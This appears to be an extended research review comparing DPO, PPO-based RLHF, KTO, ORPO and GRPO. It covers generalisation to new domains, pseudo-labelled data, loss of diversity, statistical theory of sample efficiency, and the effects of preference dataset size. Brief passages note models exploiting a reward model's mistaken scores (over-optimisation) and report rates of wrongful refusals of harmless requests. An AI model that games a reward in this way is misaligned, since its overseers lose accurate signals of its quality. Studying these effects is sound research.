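DPO and PPO perform similarly, each doing better on one of the new collections, and both perform much better than KTO and ORPO. By the judge's ratings, DPO and PPO wrongly refused at most about 2% of harmless requests, so their safety did not come from blanket refusals. Best-of-16 sampling used the same reward model as PPO but barely helped, presumably because the fine-tuned model so rarely wrote a safe answer that the 16 samples often contained none.

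These results probably differ from those of the cybercrime experiment because the training data was broader. Karouzos and colleagues trained on one category of harm and tested on others, whereas Janiak and colleagues trained on many categories. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that safety datasets cover so many domains that a truly new one is hard to define. BeaverTails and DataAdvisor may contain new wording for mostly familiar harms.

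Even so, the ranking of the direct methods can change with the model. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2, the model trained with DPO gave harmful answers to 42% of the prompts in each new collection, and the one trained with KTO to 17% and 16%. They didn't train Qwen2 with PPO, so the evidence for the near-tie between DPO and PPO comes from one old model.

### Borrowing labels from a larger model

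The largest gains in the 2026 domain tests came from training on data from the new domain. Karouzos and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write three summaries of each news article. They then made pairs with Llama's summary as the chosen response and the human-written summary as the rejected one. Researchers call these pseudo-labels because no person compared the summaries. The team ran both training stages on these pairs, and did the same for cooking questions and violent requests.

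Llama's win rate on news summaries was 83.4% with fine-tuning alone, 80.2% with GRPO, 78.5% with DPO and 61.4% with PPO, so preference training did not improve on imitating the larger model. On violent requests, the GRPO-trained model's safety score rose from 39.5% to 95.6%. Fine-tuning OLMo on pseudo-labels brought its safety score for violence to 95.6%. DPO on the same data then cut the score to 63.1%, while KTO and ORPO left it above 95%.

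These policies were trained on the new domain, so their scores aren't evidence about performance on unseen prompts. The scores are also inflated, because the judge's ratings and the labels rest on the same assumption. In a check on 200 pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred the larger model's news summary to the human one 96.5% of the time.

The policies could have improved because the labels came from a stronger writer or because they concerned news. To separate the two explanations, the team had the same large model summarise Reddit posts and trained on those summaries instead. DPO's win rate on news was 58.1% with the original Reddit data, 62.9% with the large model's Reddit summaries and 78.5% with its news summaries. The team concludes that most of the benefit comes from data in the right domain.

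The scores on Reddit posts complicate this conclusion. Fine-tuning on the large model's Reddit summaries gave a win rate of 72.4% on Reddit, while fine-tuning on its news summaries gave 95.7%. The news data was better even on Reddit, so relevance to the test domain can't be the whole explanation. Size probably isn't the explanation either, because although the news set was about three times larger, a tenth of it worked almost as well. Training on longer texts may make a model better at summarising any text.

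The gains came with a loss of variety. To measure it, the team had each policy write 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles, turned every summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed

$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \text{average cosine similarity between pairs of summaries}$$

A diversity score of zero means that all 16 summaries of an article have the same content. After training on Reddit alone, fine-tuning scored 0.46, GRPO 0.35, DPO 0.24 and PPO 0.21. With pseudo-labels, fine-tuning and all three direct methods fell to 0.07 or 0.08, while GRPO scored 0.25 and PPO 0.22. The team credits reinforcement learning with preserving diversity because the policies it trains learn from their own varied responses. This holds for the pseudo-labelled data, but after training on Reddit alone, PPO produced the least varied summaries of any method.

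Someone who reads only one summary of each article may not care whether the other 15 would have been similar, but is more likely to notice when summaries of different articles are alike. Summaries of a piece on food fads, a travel article about a Greek island and a football column all followed the same template, saying what the article discusses, then what the author argues or describes, then what the article recommends. About 10% of the pseudo-labelled policy's summaries fitted that template, close to the large model's rate, compared with 0.2% of the human-written ones. GPT-5-nano judged one article at a time, so the win rate doesn't reflect this repetition.

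### Harder instructions, other languages and older skills

Both 2026 comparisons build on *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), which compared supervised fine-tuning, best-of-N sampling and RLHF with PPO on summarisation and instruction following. RLHF generalised better to new inputs than supervised fine-tuning, and its advantage grew as the inputs became less like the training data, but its responses were much less varied. This result favours learning from preferences over imitating demonstrations, but it doesn't show whether DPO has the same advantage. The 2026 results for Llama's news summaries suggest that it can.

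Janiak and colleagues reused Kirk's instruction-following tests and added methods that train directly on preference data. One test uses instructions from a different collection, AlpacaEval, and another uses instructions similar to those in training but harder, because they require several steps in sequence. They used Llama 3.1 70B to judge whether each answer was at least as accurate and complete as a reference answer.

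| Answers at least as good as the reference | Training source | AlpacaEval | Harder instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 76.1% | 62.0% | 75.8% |
| PPO | 76.2% | 58.9% | 74.5% |
| DPO | 77.9% | 63.4% | 82.7% |
| KTO | 78.3% | 65.8% | 83.9% |

The four methods score within about 2 points of one another on familiar prompts, so this comparison comes close to the condition that the Reddit experiment failed to meet. On these figures, DPO and KTO generalise better than PPO, especially to harder instructions. But the paper's appendix gives a second set of PPO results, 65.7% on AlpacaEval and 84.2% on harder instructions, which would put PPO level with KTO. The policy in the second set is also much wordier, so those results may come from an older PPO model that the paper mentions. The ranking is unreliable until someone resolves the discrepancy.

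Another reason for caution is that DPO's answers tended to be long, and completeness counted towards the score. Three human annotators agreed with the judge on 78% of its accuracy ratings but only 63% of its conciseness ratings, and they checked answers from other, larger models. In a further test, on summaries of Reddit posts, PPO, DPO and KTO all scored about 83% on an automatic detector of unsupported claims.

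Prompts can also differ from the training data in language. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained models with GRPO in eleven languages, one at a time, and tested each model in all the other languages. Much of the improvement carried over, especially between languages with plenty of text available, but less of it carried over to languages with little text. Training in Swahili raised Swahili scores by 32 points on average, while training in Telugu, the next-best language, raised them by about 20. The study used reasoning problems and did not include DPO. It is evidence that reinforcement learning can carry a skill into a new language, but it did not test whether human preferences transfer.

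*StatLLaMA* (2026), a small study that adapted a Llama model to statistics, suggests the opposite of the Reddit experiment. It tested GRPO and DPO as the final training stage. GRPO modestly improved performance in statistics but frequently damaged general abilities, while DPO kept or restored general reasoning without losing the specialist knowledge. However, the two methods started from partly different fine-tuned models, and keeping an old skill is easier than applying a new preference to unfamiliar prompts.

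### What a decisive test would need

A fair comparison would use policies that score equally well on the training domain. Researchers could save each policy at many points in training, with several strengths of the KL penalty, and plot the score on news against the score on Reddit. They could then take a DPO policy that wins on about 63% of Reddit posts, as GRPO's did, and see whether it wins on more or less than 59% of news articles. They should also compare the best policy each method can produce, because developers would use that one. Several training runs per setting would show how much of a difference is due to chance, which might explain OLMo's odd results.

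Such a test should also let RLHF use unlabelled prompts from the new domain, which its supporters consider its main advantage. This would mean training a reward model on Reddit comparisons and using it to score the policy's summaries of news articles during reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues did not try this. Their reward models either scored summaries of Reddit posts or were trained on pseudo-labelled news.

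Testing on one new domain isn't enough, because domains can differ in several ways at once. *TPO* (2026), which proposes a version of DPO for such cases, distinguishes changes in the groups of people a model serves, in their prompts, and in what people within a group prefer. Going from Reddit to news changes the prompts and probably also what readers want from a summary. If news readers have different tastes, a policy that learned Reddit users' tastes perfectly will score badly, and no method could have learned the difference from Reddit comparisons alone. A good experiment would first change only the prompts, keeping the same judges and instructions, and then change the judges.

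Humans should judge at least the final comparison. This is affordable if they compare the two policies' responses directly, because with about 1,100 judgements on separate prompts, a preference of 53% to 47% would be two standard errors from a tie. Each judge should also read several responses in a row from the same policy, because a template like the one in the pseudo-labelled summaries is easy to miss in a single response.

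## What statistical theory predicts for small and large preference datasets

Most tests on new domains used only one size of preference dataset, so they can't show whether more comparisons would favour DPO or RLHF. Swamy and colleagues' equivalence proof implies that dataset size shouldn't favour either method, but only if the reward models and the policies can express exactly the same rewards. Two theoretical papers analyse what happens without that condition, and how quickly each method's error shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

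### Two formulas for the shortfall

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analyse a simplified problem in which a list of numbers, called features, describes each response to a prompt. The true reward lies between 0 and 1 and is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features. The reward model has to learn the weights. The policy is log-linear:

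$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot \psi(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\theta \cdot \psi(x,y')}}$$

Here $\psi(x,y)$ is a list of $d_P$ features, which may differ from the reward model's, and $\theta$ contains the policy's weights. People choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and both methods find the exact optimum for their $n$ comparisons. The policy's features can also express any reward that the reward model can.

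The paper judges each policy by its shortfall, which is how much less true reward it earns on average than the best possible policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfalls are

$$\text{RLHF: bias} + \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO: bias} + \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

The bias comes from the KL penalty, so collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce it. Both methods maximise reward minus this penalty, but the shortfall includes only reward. If $\pi_{\text{best}}$ is the policy with the highest true reward, the bias is at most $\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{best}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. For example, if the best policy always gives one response that the reference model gives 5% of the time, the divergence is $-\log 0.05$, or about 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bias is then at most about 0.3.

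Lowering $\beta$ shrinks the penalty term. Nika and colleagues point out that RLHF can set $\beta$ to zero because its other term doesn't depend on $\beta$. DPO can't do this, because its other term would become infinite. In practice, developers keep some penalty in RLHF too.

### Where the two errors cross

Suppose that the reward model and the policy both have $d$ features. The errors that depend on $n$ are equal when

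$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} = \frac{d}{\beta n}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad n = \frac{d}{\beta^2}$$

For $d$ = 1,000 and $\beta$ = 0.1, this gives 100,000 comparisons. RLHF has a smaller error than DPO with fewer comparisons than this, and a larger error with more. The last column of the table shows DPO's error if $\beta$ changes with dataset size.

| Comparisons | RLHF | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = √(d/n) |
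|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.32 (β = 0.32) |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 (β = 0.10) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.032 (β = 0.032) |

The crossing point is very sensitive to $\beta$, falling to 4,000 comparisons when $\beta$ is 0.5 and rising to 10 million when $\beta$ is 0.01. It also rises if the policy needs more features than the reward model. With 10,000 features for the policy, 1,000 for the reward model and $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO needs more than 10 million comparisons to overtake RLHF.

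At a fixed $\beta$, DPO's faster improvement reduces only part of its error, because the bias remains. In the example above, a million comparisons reduce the other part to 0.01, but the bias may still be 0.3. To reduce the total, developers would have to lower $\beta$ as the dataset grows, which makes the other part larger. Nika and colleagues find that the best compromise is a $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. DPO's total error then shrinks as $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, the same rate as RLHF's, and with equal numbers of features the two error curves no longer cross.

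DPO should therefore need a higher $\beta$ on a small dataset than on a large one. This prediction is less certain for very large datasets, because the theorem assumes a fixed limit on the size of the policy's weights. In a log-linear policy, the weights needed to express the optimum grow in proportion to $1/\beta$.

### When the right reward or policy is out of reach

The formulas so far assume that the true reward is linear in the reward model's features. If it isn't, the best linear reward will be wrong by up to some amount $\varepsilon$, which can add as much as $2\varepsilon$ to RLHF's shortfall, and collecting more comparisons doesn't remove this addition. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the addition can be as large as 0.1, a tenth of the reward scale.

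DPO does not train a separate reward model, so it avoids the error that such a model can introduce. Nika and colleagues prove that DPO's extra shortfall is at most the smaller of $2\varepsilon$ and a multiple of $\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{lin}} \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximises true reward minus the KL penalty and $\pi_{\text{lin}}$ is the best log-linear approximation to it. If the divergence stays bounded, lowering $\beta$ as the dataset grows makes this extra shortfall vanish.

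That condition is stronger than it looks. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard identity in its proofs: $\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ equals the amount by which a policy $\pi$ falls short of $\pi^*$ in reward minus penalty. If the best log-linear policy falls short by 0.05 at every value of $\beta$, its divergence must be $0.05/\beta$, which grows as $\beta$ shrinks and keeps the product at 0.05. DPO therefore avoids the error only if its policies can come close to the optimal one.

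Shi and colleagues generalise this into a comparison that isn't limited to linear models. They assume unlimited preference data and exact optimisation, and ask whether the available reward models can express the true reward and whether the available policies include the optimal one. They score policies by true reward minus the KL penalty, the quantity both methods aim to maximise.

| | Policies include the optimal one | Policies don't include it |
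|---|---|---|
| Reward models can express the true reward | Both methods reach the optimal policy | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better |
| Reward models can't express it | DPO does at least as well as RLHF, and sometimes better | Either can do better |

An example with three responses shows how DPO can underperform even with unlimited data. Two of the responses are equally good and the third is bad. The bad response's features are the average of the features of the two good ones, so a log-linear policy can make it less likely only by favouring one good response over the other. People choose each good response over the other equally often, so DPO fits their choices best by giving the two equal probability. The bad response then has the same probability as each good one, and the policy produces it a third of the time.

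RLHF first learns the true reward, then optimises for the best policy available. The reward doesn't require a balance between the good responses, so RLHF gives one of them much more probability than the others. With the numbers in one of the proofs, this cuts the bad response's probability to about 12%. Training DPO on new responses from the current policy doesn't help. It returns to equal probabilities even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective close to RLHF's.

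The result reverses if the reward model has the limited features and the policy is unrestricted. The best reward function the model can learn gives all three responses the same reward, so RLHF leaves the reference model unchanged, while DPO finds the optimal policy.

When the reward models and the policies are limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy, as the equivalence proof implies. DPO on new responses can then do better than either method, because it fits preferences among the responses that the policy now tends to write. When the limits differ, RLHF can produce a worse policy than DPO even with a richer set of reward models. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which RLHF learns a more accurate reward than DPO's implicit one, but the restricted policies can't make good use of it.

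They also approximated these cases with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and another model's scores as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better when only the policy was limited, while DPO did better whenever the reward model was limited, with or without limits on the policy. But these runs used online DPO, so they are only weak evidence for the table's predictions about DPO on a fixed dataset.

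It is hard to say which case applies to a large language model. Shi and colleagues think that a policy is more likely to be inadequate than a reward model of the same size, because the policy has to learn a harder function. That would favour RLHF. But developers often make the reward model smaller than the policy. For InstructGPT, OpenAI paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy, and a reward model that small might be the weaker part.

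### How a sparse reward becomes a dense policy

Shi and colleagues find that RLHF has an advantage when the dataset is limited, even if both models are adequate and have the same number of features. This finding is a more precise version of the argument that judging a response is simpler than writing one.

In that argument, the value of each token depends on what may follow it. With the reference model included, the value of the first token in a two-token response, $a$ and then $b$, is

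$$q(a) = \beta \log \sum_b \pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid a)\, e^{\,r(a,b)/\beta}$$

This value depends on both the reward and the reference model's probabilities. Suppose a good second token earns a reward of 1, any other earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the reference model picks a good second token 90% of the time after $a$, then $q(a)$ is 0.99. If it does so only 10% of the time, $q(a)$ is 0.77. A DPO policy has to learn these differences as well as the reward.

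The extra work matters if the reward is sparse, meaning only $k$ of its $d$ weights are nonzero. Shi and colleagues argue that sparse rewards are common because people often base decisions on a few factors, such as a phone's price. They cite measurements by Yao, He and Gastpar in which a reward model with frozen features needed only 4.2–7.5% of its weights.

For their theorem, they construct a task in which the reward is sparse and the value function isn't. Write $\psi(a)$ for the $d$ features of the first token and $\psi_1(b)$ for one feature of the second. The reward is

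$$\frac{r(a,b)}{\beta} = w_{\text{sparse}} \cdot \psi(a) + f(a,b), \qquad f(a,b) = \psi_1(b) + w_{\text{dense}} \cdot \psi(a)$$

The vector $w_{\text{sparse}}$ has $k$ non-zero weights, and $w_{\text{dense}}$ can have up to $d$. Both models receive $f(a,b)$ as a feature with a known weight. The reward model can add this weighted feature to the score, so it only has to learn the $k$ non-zero weights in $w_{\text{sparse}}$.

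The policy can't use the feature in this way because $w_{\text{dense}} \cdot \psi(a)$ is the same for every option when it chooses the second token. The term therefore cancels, just as $Z(x)$ cancels in the derivation of DPO. The policy has to account for this term when choosing the first token, where it needs the weights $w_{\text{sparse}} + w_{\text{dense}}$. Nearly all of these can be nonzero, so the policy has $d$ weights to learn.

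Leaving out constants, the mean squared errors in the learned differences between rewards are

$$\text{reward learning: } \frac{k \log d}{n}, \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n}$$

With $d$ = 1,000 features and $k$ = 50 non-zero weights, $k \log d$ is about 345. Reward learning then needs roughly a third as many comparisons as DPO for the same error, whatever the size of the dataset. If the share of non-zero weights stays at 5%, this advantage shrinks as the number of features grows. At a million features, reward learning needs about 70% as many comparisons as DPO.

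The figure of one third also depends on an unusual way of training the reward model. Training must find the best reward with at most 50 non-zero weights, and there are about $10^{85}$ ways to choose 50 features from 1,000. A practical alternative penalises the total size of the weights, but its error is only guaranteed to shrink as $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$.

| Comparisons | Reward learning, exact sparse method | Reward learning, practical method | DPO |
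|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.035 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.0035 | 0.059 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00035 | 0.019 | 0.0010 |

Above about 2,900 comparisons, the practical method's guarantee is worse than DPO's. The method may do much better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't establish that it beats DPO. Developers normally train reward models by plain maximum likelihood instead, and the guarantee for that in this task is of order $d/n$, the same as DPO's. Applying the result to real reward models therefore requires assuming that ordinary training finds sparse or otherwise simple rewards without an explicit constraint or penalty that favours them. Swamy and colleagues' explanation of RLHF's advantage requires a similar assumption.

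The result for the trained policies is weaker still. With the exact sparse method, RLHF's shortfall is at most of order $\sqrt{kd \log d / n}$, while DPO's is at least of order $d^2/n$ in the worst case. For $d$ = 1,000 and $k$ = 50, RLHF's upper limit is below DPO's lower limit only with fewer than about 2.9 million comparisons. But DPO's lower limit holds only above roughly $d^2$ comparisons, which is 1 million, or 7 million with the logarithm in the formal statement. Unless the constants are favourable, the theorem proves an advantage for RLHF's policy over a narrow range of dataset sizes at best.

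### Where the two papers disagree

Shi and colleagues note that DPO and RLHF need the same number of comparisons in a simple linear bandit, where the policy picks a whole response at once and the reward model and policy use the same features. The reward is then $\beta\,\theta \cdot \psi(y)$ and the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\theta \cdot \psi(y)}$, so both methods estimate the same weights $\theta$ by the same logistic regression.

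This appears to contradict the crossing point at 100,000 comparisons. Nika and colleagues also use linear rewards and log-linear policies, each with 1,000 features in that example. If the features are the same and both methods use the same $\beta$, they produce the same policy, so neither can outperform the other.

The likely explanation is that the formulas describe different worst cases. For RLHF, Nika and colleagues take the lower limit from earlier work on hard problems for any method that learns from comparisons. For DPO, they construct a separate example. If both methods produce the same policy, it must satisfy both upper limits, and therefore the smaller one. The crossing point is where one formula becomes more informative than the other. It predicts a change in which method performs better only if the two models have different features.

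The papers also give different reasons for RLHF's advantage. Nika and colleagues attribute it to the reward model having fewer features than the policy. They argue, without proving it, that this is most likely when a response is a sequence of decisions, as when a language model writes token by token. In Shi and colleagues' analysis, the two have the same number of features, and the advantage comes from sparsity alone.

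The papers' predictions for large datasets also differ. In Nika and colleagues' formulas, DPO does better than RLHF once the dataset is large enough, if $\beta$ stays fixed. In Shi and colleagues' result, reward learning keeps the same proportional advantage at every size, while the absolute difference shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. Shi and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons is consistent with reward learning doing better when data is scarce. In both analyses, more comparisons won't fix a reward model that can't express the true reward, and DPO may do better in that case.

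### Applying the bounds to real models

All of these formulas depend on $d$, which has no obvious value for a language model. If $d$ is the number of trainable weights, the RLHF error formula, $\sqrt{d/n}$, gives about 360 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback's 60,908 pairs, although the error is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Whenever there are fewer comparisons than dimensions ($n$ is below $d$), both formulas give errors above 1, so neither guarantees anything. Nika and colleagues nevertheless say that this is the usual case for language models and that RLHF then has the smaller shortfall. Their theorem for DPO also requires a minimum number of comparisons. If only the last layer counts, $d$ is a few thousand and the formulas become more useful, but this assumes the rest of the network is fixed, and normal training changes it.

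The constants matter as well. Both of Nika and colleagues' formulas include a factor that grows as the comparisons cover the features less well, and it can't be small when there are many features. They scale the features so that each response's feature vector has a length of at most 1. With 1,000 features, the comparisons must then vary very little in at least one direction, which makes the factor at least 16. With a factor of 16, RLHF's error at 100,000 comparisons is about 1.6 instead of 0.1, and reaching 0.1 takes 25 million comparisons.

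Real training also stops long before the exact optimum. Nika and colleagues give an upper bound on the optimisation error that remains after $t$ steps of gradient descent on the whole dataset. The bound shrinks as $(1 - 1/n)^t$ for the reward model and $(1 - \beta/n)^t$ for DPO. With $n = 100{,}000$ comparisons and $\beta = 0.1$, it halves every 69,000 steps for the reward model and every 690,000 for DPO. This is very pessimistic, since in practice both usually need only a few passes over the data. Still, the bounds suggest that a low $\beta$ can slow DPO down as well as make it more sensitive to a small dataset.

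The biggest limitation concerns unseen prompts. Nika and colleagues draw the training and test prompts from the same distribution. Shi and colleagues leave prompts out of their finite-data analysis and measure the learned reward's error on the training pairs themselves. Their lower bound for DPO's policy does involve unfamiliar text, since almost none of the tokens in the vocabulary appear in the preference data. But they choose those tokens' features to make DPO's errors as damaging as possible, and real users' requests are unlikely to produce such a bad case.

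A linear model also makes generalisation to new prompts look easier than it is, because the theory assumes that one set of weights is right for every prompt. Under that assumption, once either method has learned those weights from Reddit posts, they apply to news articles too. The only remaining obstacle is a feature that the comparisons don't cover, as in Song and colleagues' simulations, and more comparisons of Reddit summaries wouldn't cover it.

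## Measured effects of preference dataset size

In theory, a separate reward model should help most when comparisons are scarce, but the formulas don't show whether 10,000 comparisons are scarce for an 8-billion-parameter model. Researchers have therefore trained models on preference datasets of different sizes, though usually with only one of the two methods. Some of their results seem to conflict, partly because they varied different things and called them all "dataset size".

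### Four quantities called size

A preference dataset with $m$ distinct prompts and $k$ pairs of responses to each prompt contains

$$n = m \times k$$

pairs. Papers often report only $n$, although developers can raise it either by collecting more prompts or by adding pairs to the prompts they have. RLHF involves a fourth quantity, the number of unlabelled prompts that the policy responds to during reinforcement learning.

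Pairs that share a prompt also share much of their information. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose that someone wants to estimate an average from the pairs, such as how strongly people prefer short answers. If this preference varies between prompts with variance $\tau^2$, and between pairs for the same prompt with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the estimate is

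$$\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mk}$$

Collecting more pairs per prompt shrinks only the second term. If the two variances are equal, going from one pair per prompt to six cuts the total by 42%, while collecting six times as many prompts cuts it by 83%. Training a language model is much more complicated than estimating an average, but most experiments show a similar pattern.

### More pairs for the same prompts

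The clearest test comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Models trained with DPO improved when the team added distinct prompts. But they did not improve significantly when the team kept the same 64,000 prompts and raised the number of preference pairs from 64,000 to 180,000 and then 383,000.

Adding new prompts didn't always help either. In tests with real users' prompts from a collection called WildChat, adding only those the model had already seen during supervised fine-tuning gave a better average score than adding both seen and unseen ones, even though the combined set contained a larger number of distinct prompts.

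*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a much smaller experiment, in which a model completed sonnets and was scored on how closely their character sequences matched the originals. DPO on 65 pairs, one for each prompt, raised the score by 0.28 points over supervised fine-tuning. Five times as many pairs, 325 from 65 prompts, gave no gain, and the best version was the one before any DPO training. Differences this small could easily be noise.

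*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) also found that dataset size had little effect, in this case on how well models follow instructions with several requirements. DPO models satisfied 80.6% of the requirements after training on 5,000 pairs, 80.9% after 15,000 and 80.3% after 20,000. The researchers enlarged the dataset by sampling more responses until they had enough usable pairs, so the extra pairs probably added little variety in prompts.

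Reward models also benefit more from new prompts than from new responses. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on solutions to 11,000 maths questions, with each solution labelled correct or incorrect. They varied the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40 and, separately, the number of questions from an eighth of the set to all of it. Using all the questions with 5 solutions each gives 55,000 solutions, the same total as using an eighth of the questions with 40 each. For a given total, reward models trained on more questions were consistently better at picking a correct answer from several attempts. Performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions.

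*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tests a more extreme way to get extra training examples from the same data. Its version of DPO learns from comparisons between preferences, such as whether A beats B more clearly than C beats D. A set of 7,500 preferences allows about 28 million such comparisons, but accuracy fell when the team reused each preference many times, up to 16.

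These results show that the size of a preference dataset is hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts it contains. They also suggest that a developer who wants a policy to handle unfamiliar requests should spend money on new prompts before more pairs for existing prompts, although none of these tests measured performance in a new domain.

### Both methods on fewer pairs

Shi and colleagues compared a separate reward model with DPO's implicit reward on small datasets. They used two sets of labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, one marking the better response and one marking the safer response, and cut each set from 9,000 training pairs to as few as 1,000. On each subset they trained GPT-2 Large both as a reward model and with DPO, and repeated every run with three random seeds. With fewer pairs, the separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both sets of labels.

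This agrees with their theory, but the test measured only how well each method learned the reward. The team didn't train policies by reinforcement learning in this test, so it doesn't show whether RLHF would have produced better responses. The test pairs also came from the same dataset as the training pairs.

The training settings may have affected the result too. Both methods used the same learning rate, and the team says it didn't tune its settings extensively. For the largest set of safety labels, it trained the reward model for six passes over the data instead of the usual three. The reward model's lead on small datasets is therefore plausible, but the size of that lead is uncertain.

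Swamy and colleagues measured finished responses and found that the gap between DPO and training with a reward model stayed roughly constant as the dataset shrank. Both results can be right, because a model can rank responses more accurately without writing correspondingly better ones. It is also possible that the reward model's advantage grows only on datasets of a few thousand pairs.

On one of its large preference mixtures, *Tulu 3* found that PPO's average score was similar to DPO's but slightly lower. It trained a reward model on the mixture and ran PPO on the same prompts. The PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. However, *Tulu 3* trained its reward model only once and did not try to improve it. The result therefore shows that PPO needs some care to beat DPO on a large mixture, and the paper says more tuning might have raised PPO's score.

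### Why 20,000 pairs can beat 80,000

Gou and Nguyen (2024) appear to show in *Mixed Preference Optimization* that DPO can get worse with more data while RLHF gets better. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The fine-tuned model wrote two new responses to each of about 80,000 prompts, and a reward model scored them. Pairs whose scores differed by more than 2 counted as easy, which gave about 20,000 easy pairs and 60,000 hard ones.

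DPO reached an average reward of 1.907 when trained on only the easy pairs and 1.859 when trained on all pairs. It did worse when trained on only the hard pairs than on only the easy ones. PPO did better with all 80,000 prompts than with either subset.

The smaller set has a quarter as many pairs, but it also contains only pairs in which the reward model scored one response much higher than the other. Gou and Nguyen found that their reward model was much less accurate on close pairs, so the 60,000 extra pairs had less reliable labels. They add that when two responses are nearly the same, DPO's efforts to make one more likely and the other less likely partly cancel out. Measuring the effect of size alone would have needed a random 20,000 of the 80,000 pairs, with the same mix of easy and hard ones. A DPO score well below 1.859 on that set would have shown that more data helps and that difficulty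 explained the original result.

PPO gained from the larger dataset because the policy had more prompts to respond to. Even when the two original responses to a prompt were almost equally good, the policy could write a better one, while DPO could learn only from that pair and its doubtful label.

The reward model that chose the easy pairs also graded the trained policies, so a policy trained on pairs with large score differences may have learned especially well to produce what that model scores highly, even where those scores are mistaken. The paper's main results also give DPO a reward of 1.499 on the same dataset, a much larger discrepancy than the difference between 1.907 and 1.859. The lower figure may come from DPO on the dataset's original pairs. If so, using the model's own responses changed the reward several times as much as dropping three quarters of the pairs.

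*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found a similar effect in models trained to reason. From 16,500 pairs, the team picked those whose responses differed most in qualities such as how coherently one step followed another. DPO on the top 1,000 pairs improved the model on both unfamiliar tasks and tasks like those in training. Training on the top 5,000 worked about as well as training on the full set, and sometimes better. This is some of the most direct evidence that a directly trained model can do well on new tasks after seeing few comparisons. But the team again selected the pairs, so a random 5,000 might not have been enough, and the experiment did not include RLHF for comparison.

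Taking a subset can also remove a whole type of prompt. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) trained Llama 7B with both methods on parts of HH-RLHF. On the helpful-base part, DPO did no better than supervised fine-tuning. That part still has 43,774 training pairs by Gou and Nguyen's count, far more than the 1,000 that were enough to improve a reasoning model, so leaving out the harmlessness comparisons probably did more damage than having fewer pairs. The choice of subset affected PPO as well. In related tests that left out certain kinds of safety pair, PPO gave safe answers more than 92% of the time in every version, while DPO's results varied more.

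### How many comparisons a reward model needs

In RLHF, the size of the preference dataset affects the policy through the reward model. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on its labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the smaller models did little better than guessing, whatever their size. Beyond that point, more comparisons raised the gold score of the resulting policies and reduced over-optimisation. The threshold is specific to their models and labels, but it roughly indicates how many comparisons a reward model needs before it starts to be useful.

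Later work found that the benefit of more comparisons soon diminishes. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites an earlier estimate that each doubling of one dataset added about 1.1% to a reward model's accuracy, up to 65,000 examples. At that rate, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons would add only a little over 3%. The paper then tested four datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples. The accuracy gained from more data varied by dataset, and larger models gained less from each doubling than smaller ones.

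Those figures are for held-out pairs from the same dataset. The team also tested its reward models on RewardBench, a collection of chat, reasoning and safety pairs that may lie outside the training distribution. For most datasets, more data did not improve results on most RewardBench tasks, and sometimes it made them worse. About 10,000 examples, or a tenth of a dataset, could already be enough.

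In these tests, extra comparisons from one source mostly improved the reward model on that source. This weakens one argument for RLHF, that more comparisons should help a reward model generalise. As with DPO, a developer who wants the reward model to work on other sources probably needs more varied data.

### A tenth of the pseudo-labels

In a test on news summaries, Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on either all or a tenth of their pseudo-labelled pairs. In these pairs, the chosen summary is always the larger model's.

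| Win rate against human-written summaries | News, all pairs | News, a tenth | Reddit, all pairs | Reddit, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 83.37% | 83.68% | 95.70% | 92.75% |
| DPO | 78.50% | 77.08% | 95.79% | 96.30% |
| KTO | 83.01% | 84.38% | 95.37% | 95.30% |
| ORPO | 82.38% | 82.58% | 96.80% | 92.26% |

With 1,000 test articles, the differences between the full and reduced sets on news could be due to chance. The team concludes that the data's relevance matters more than its volume.

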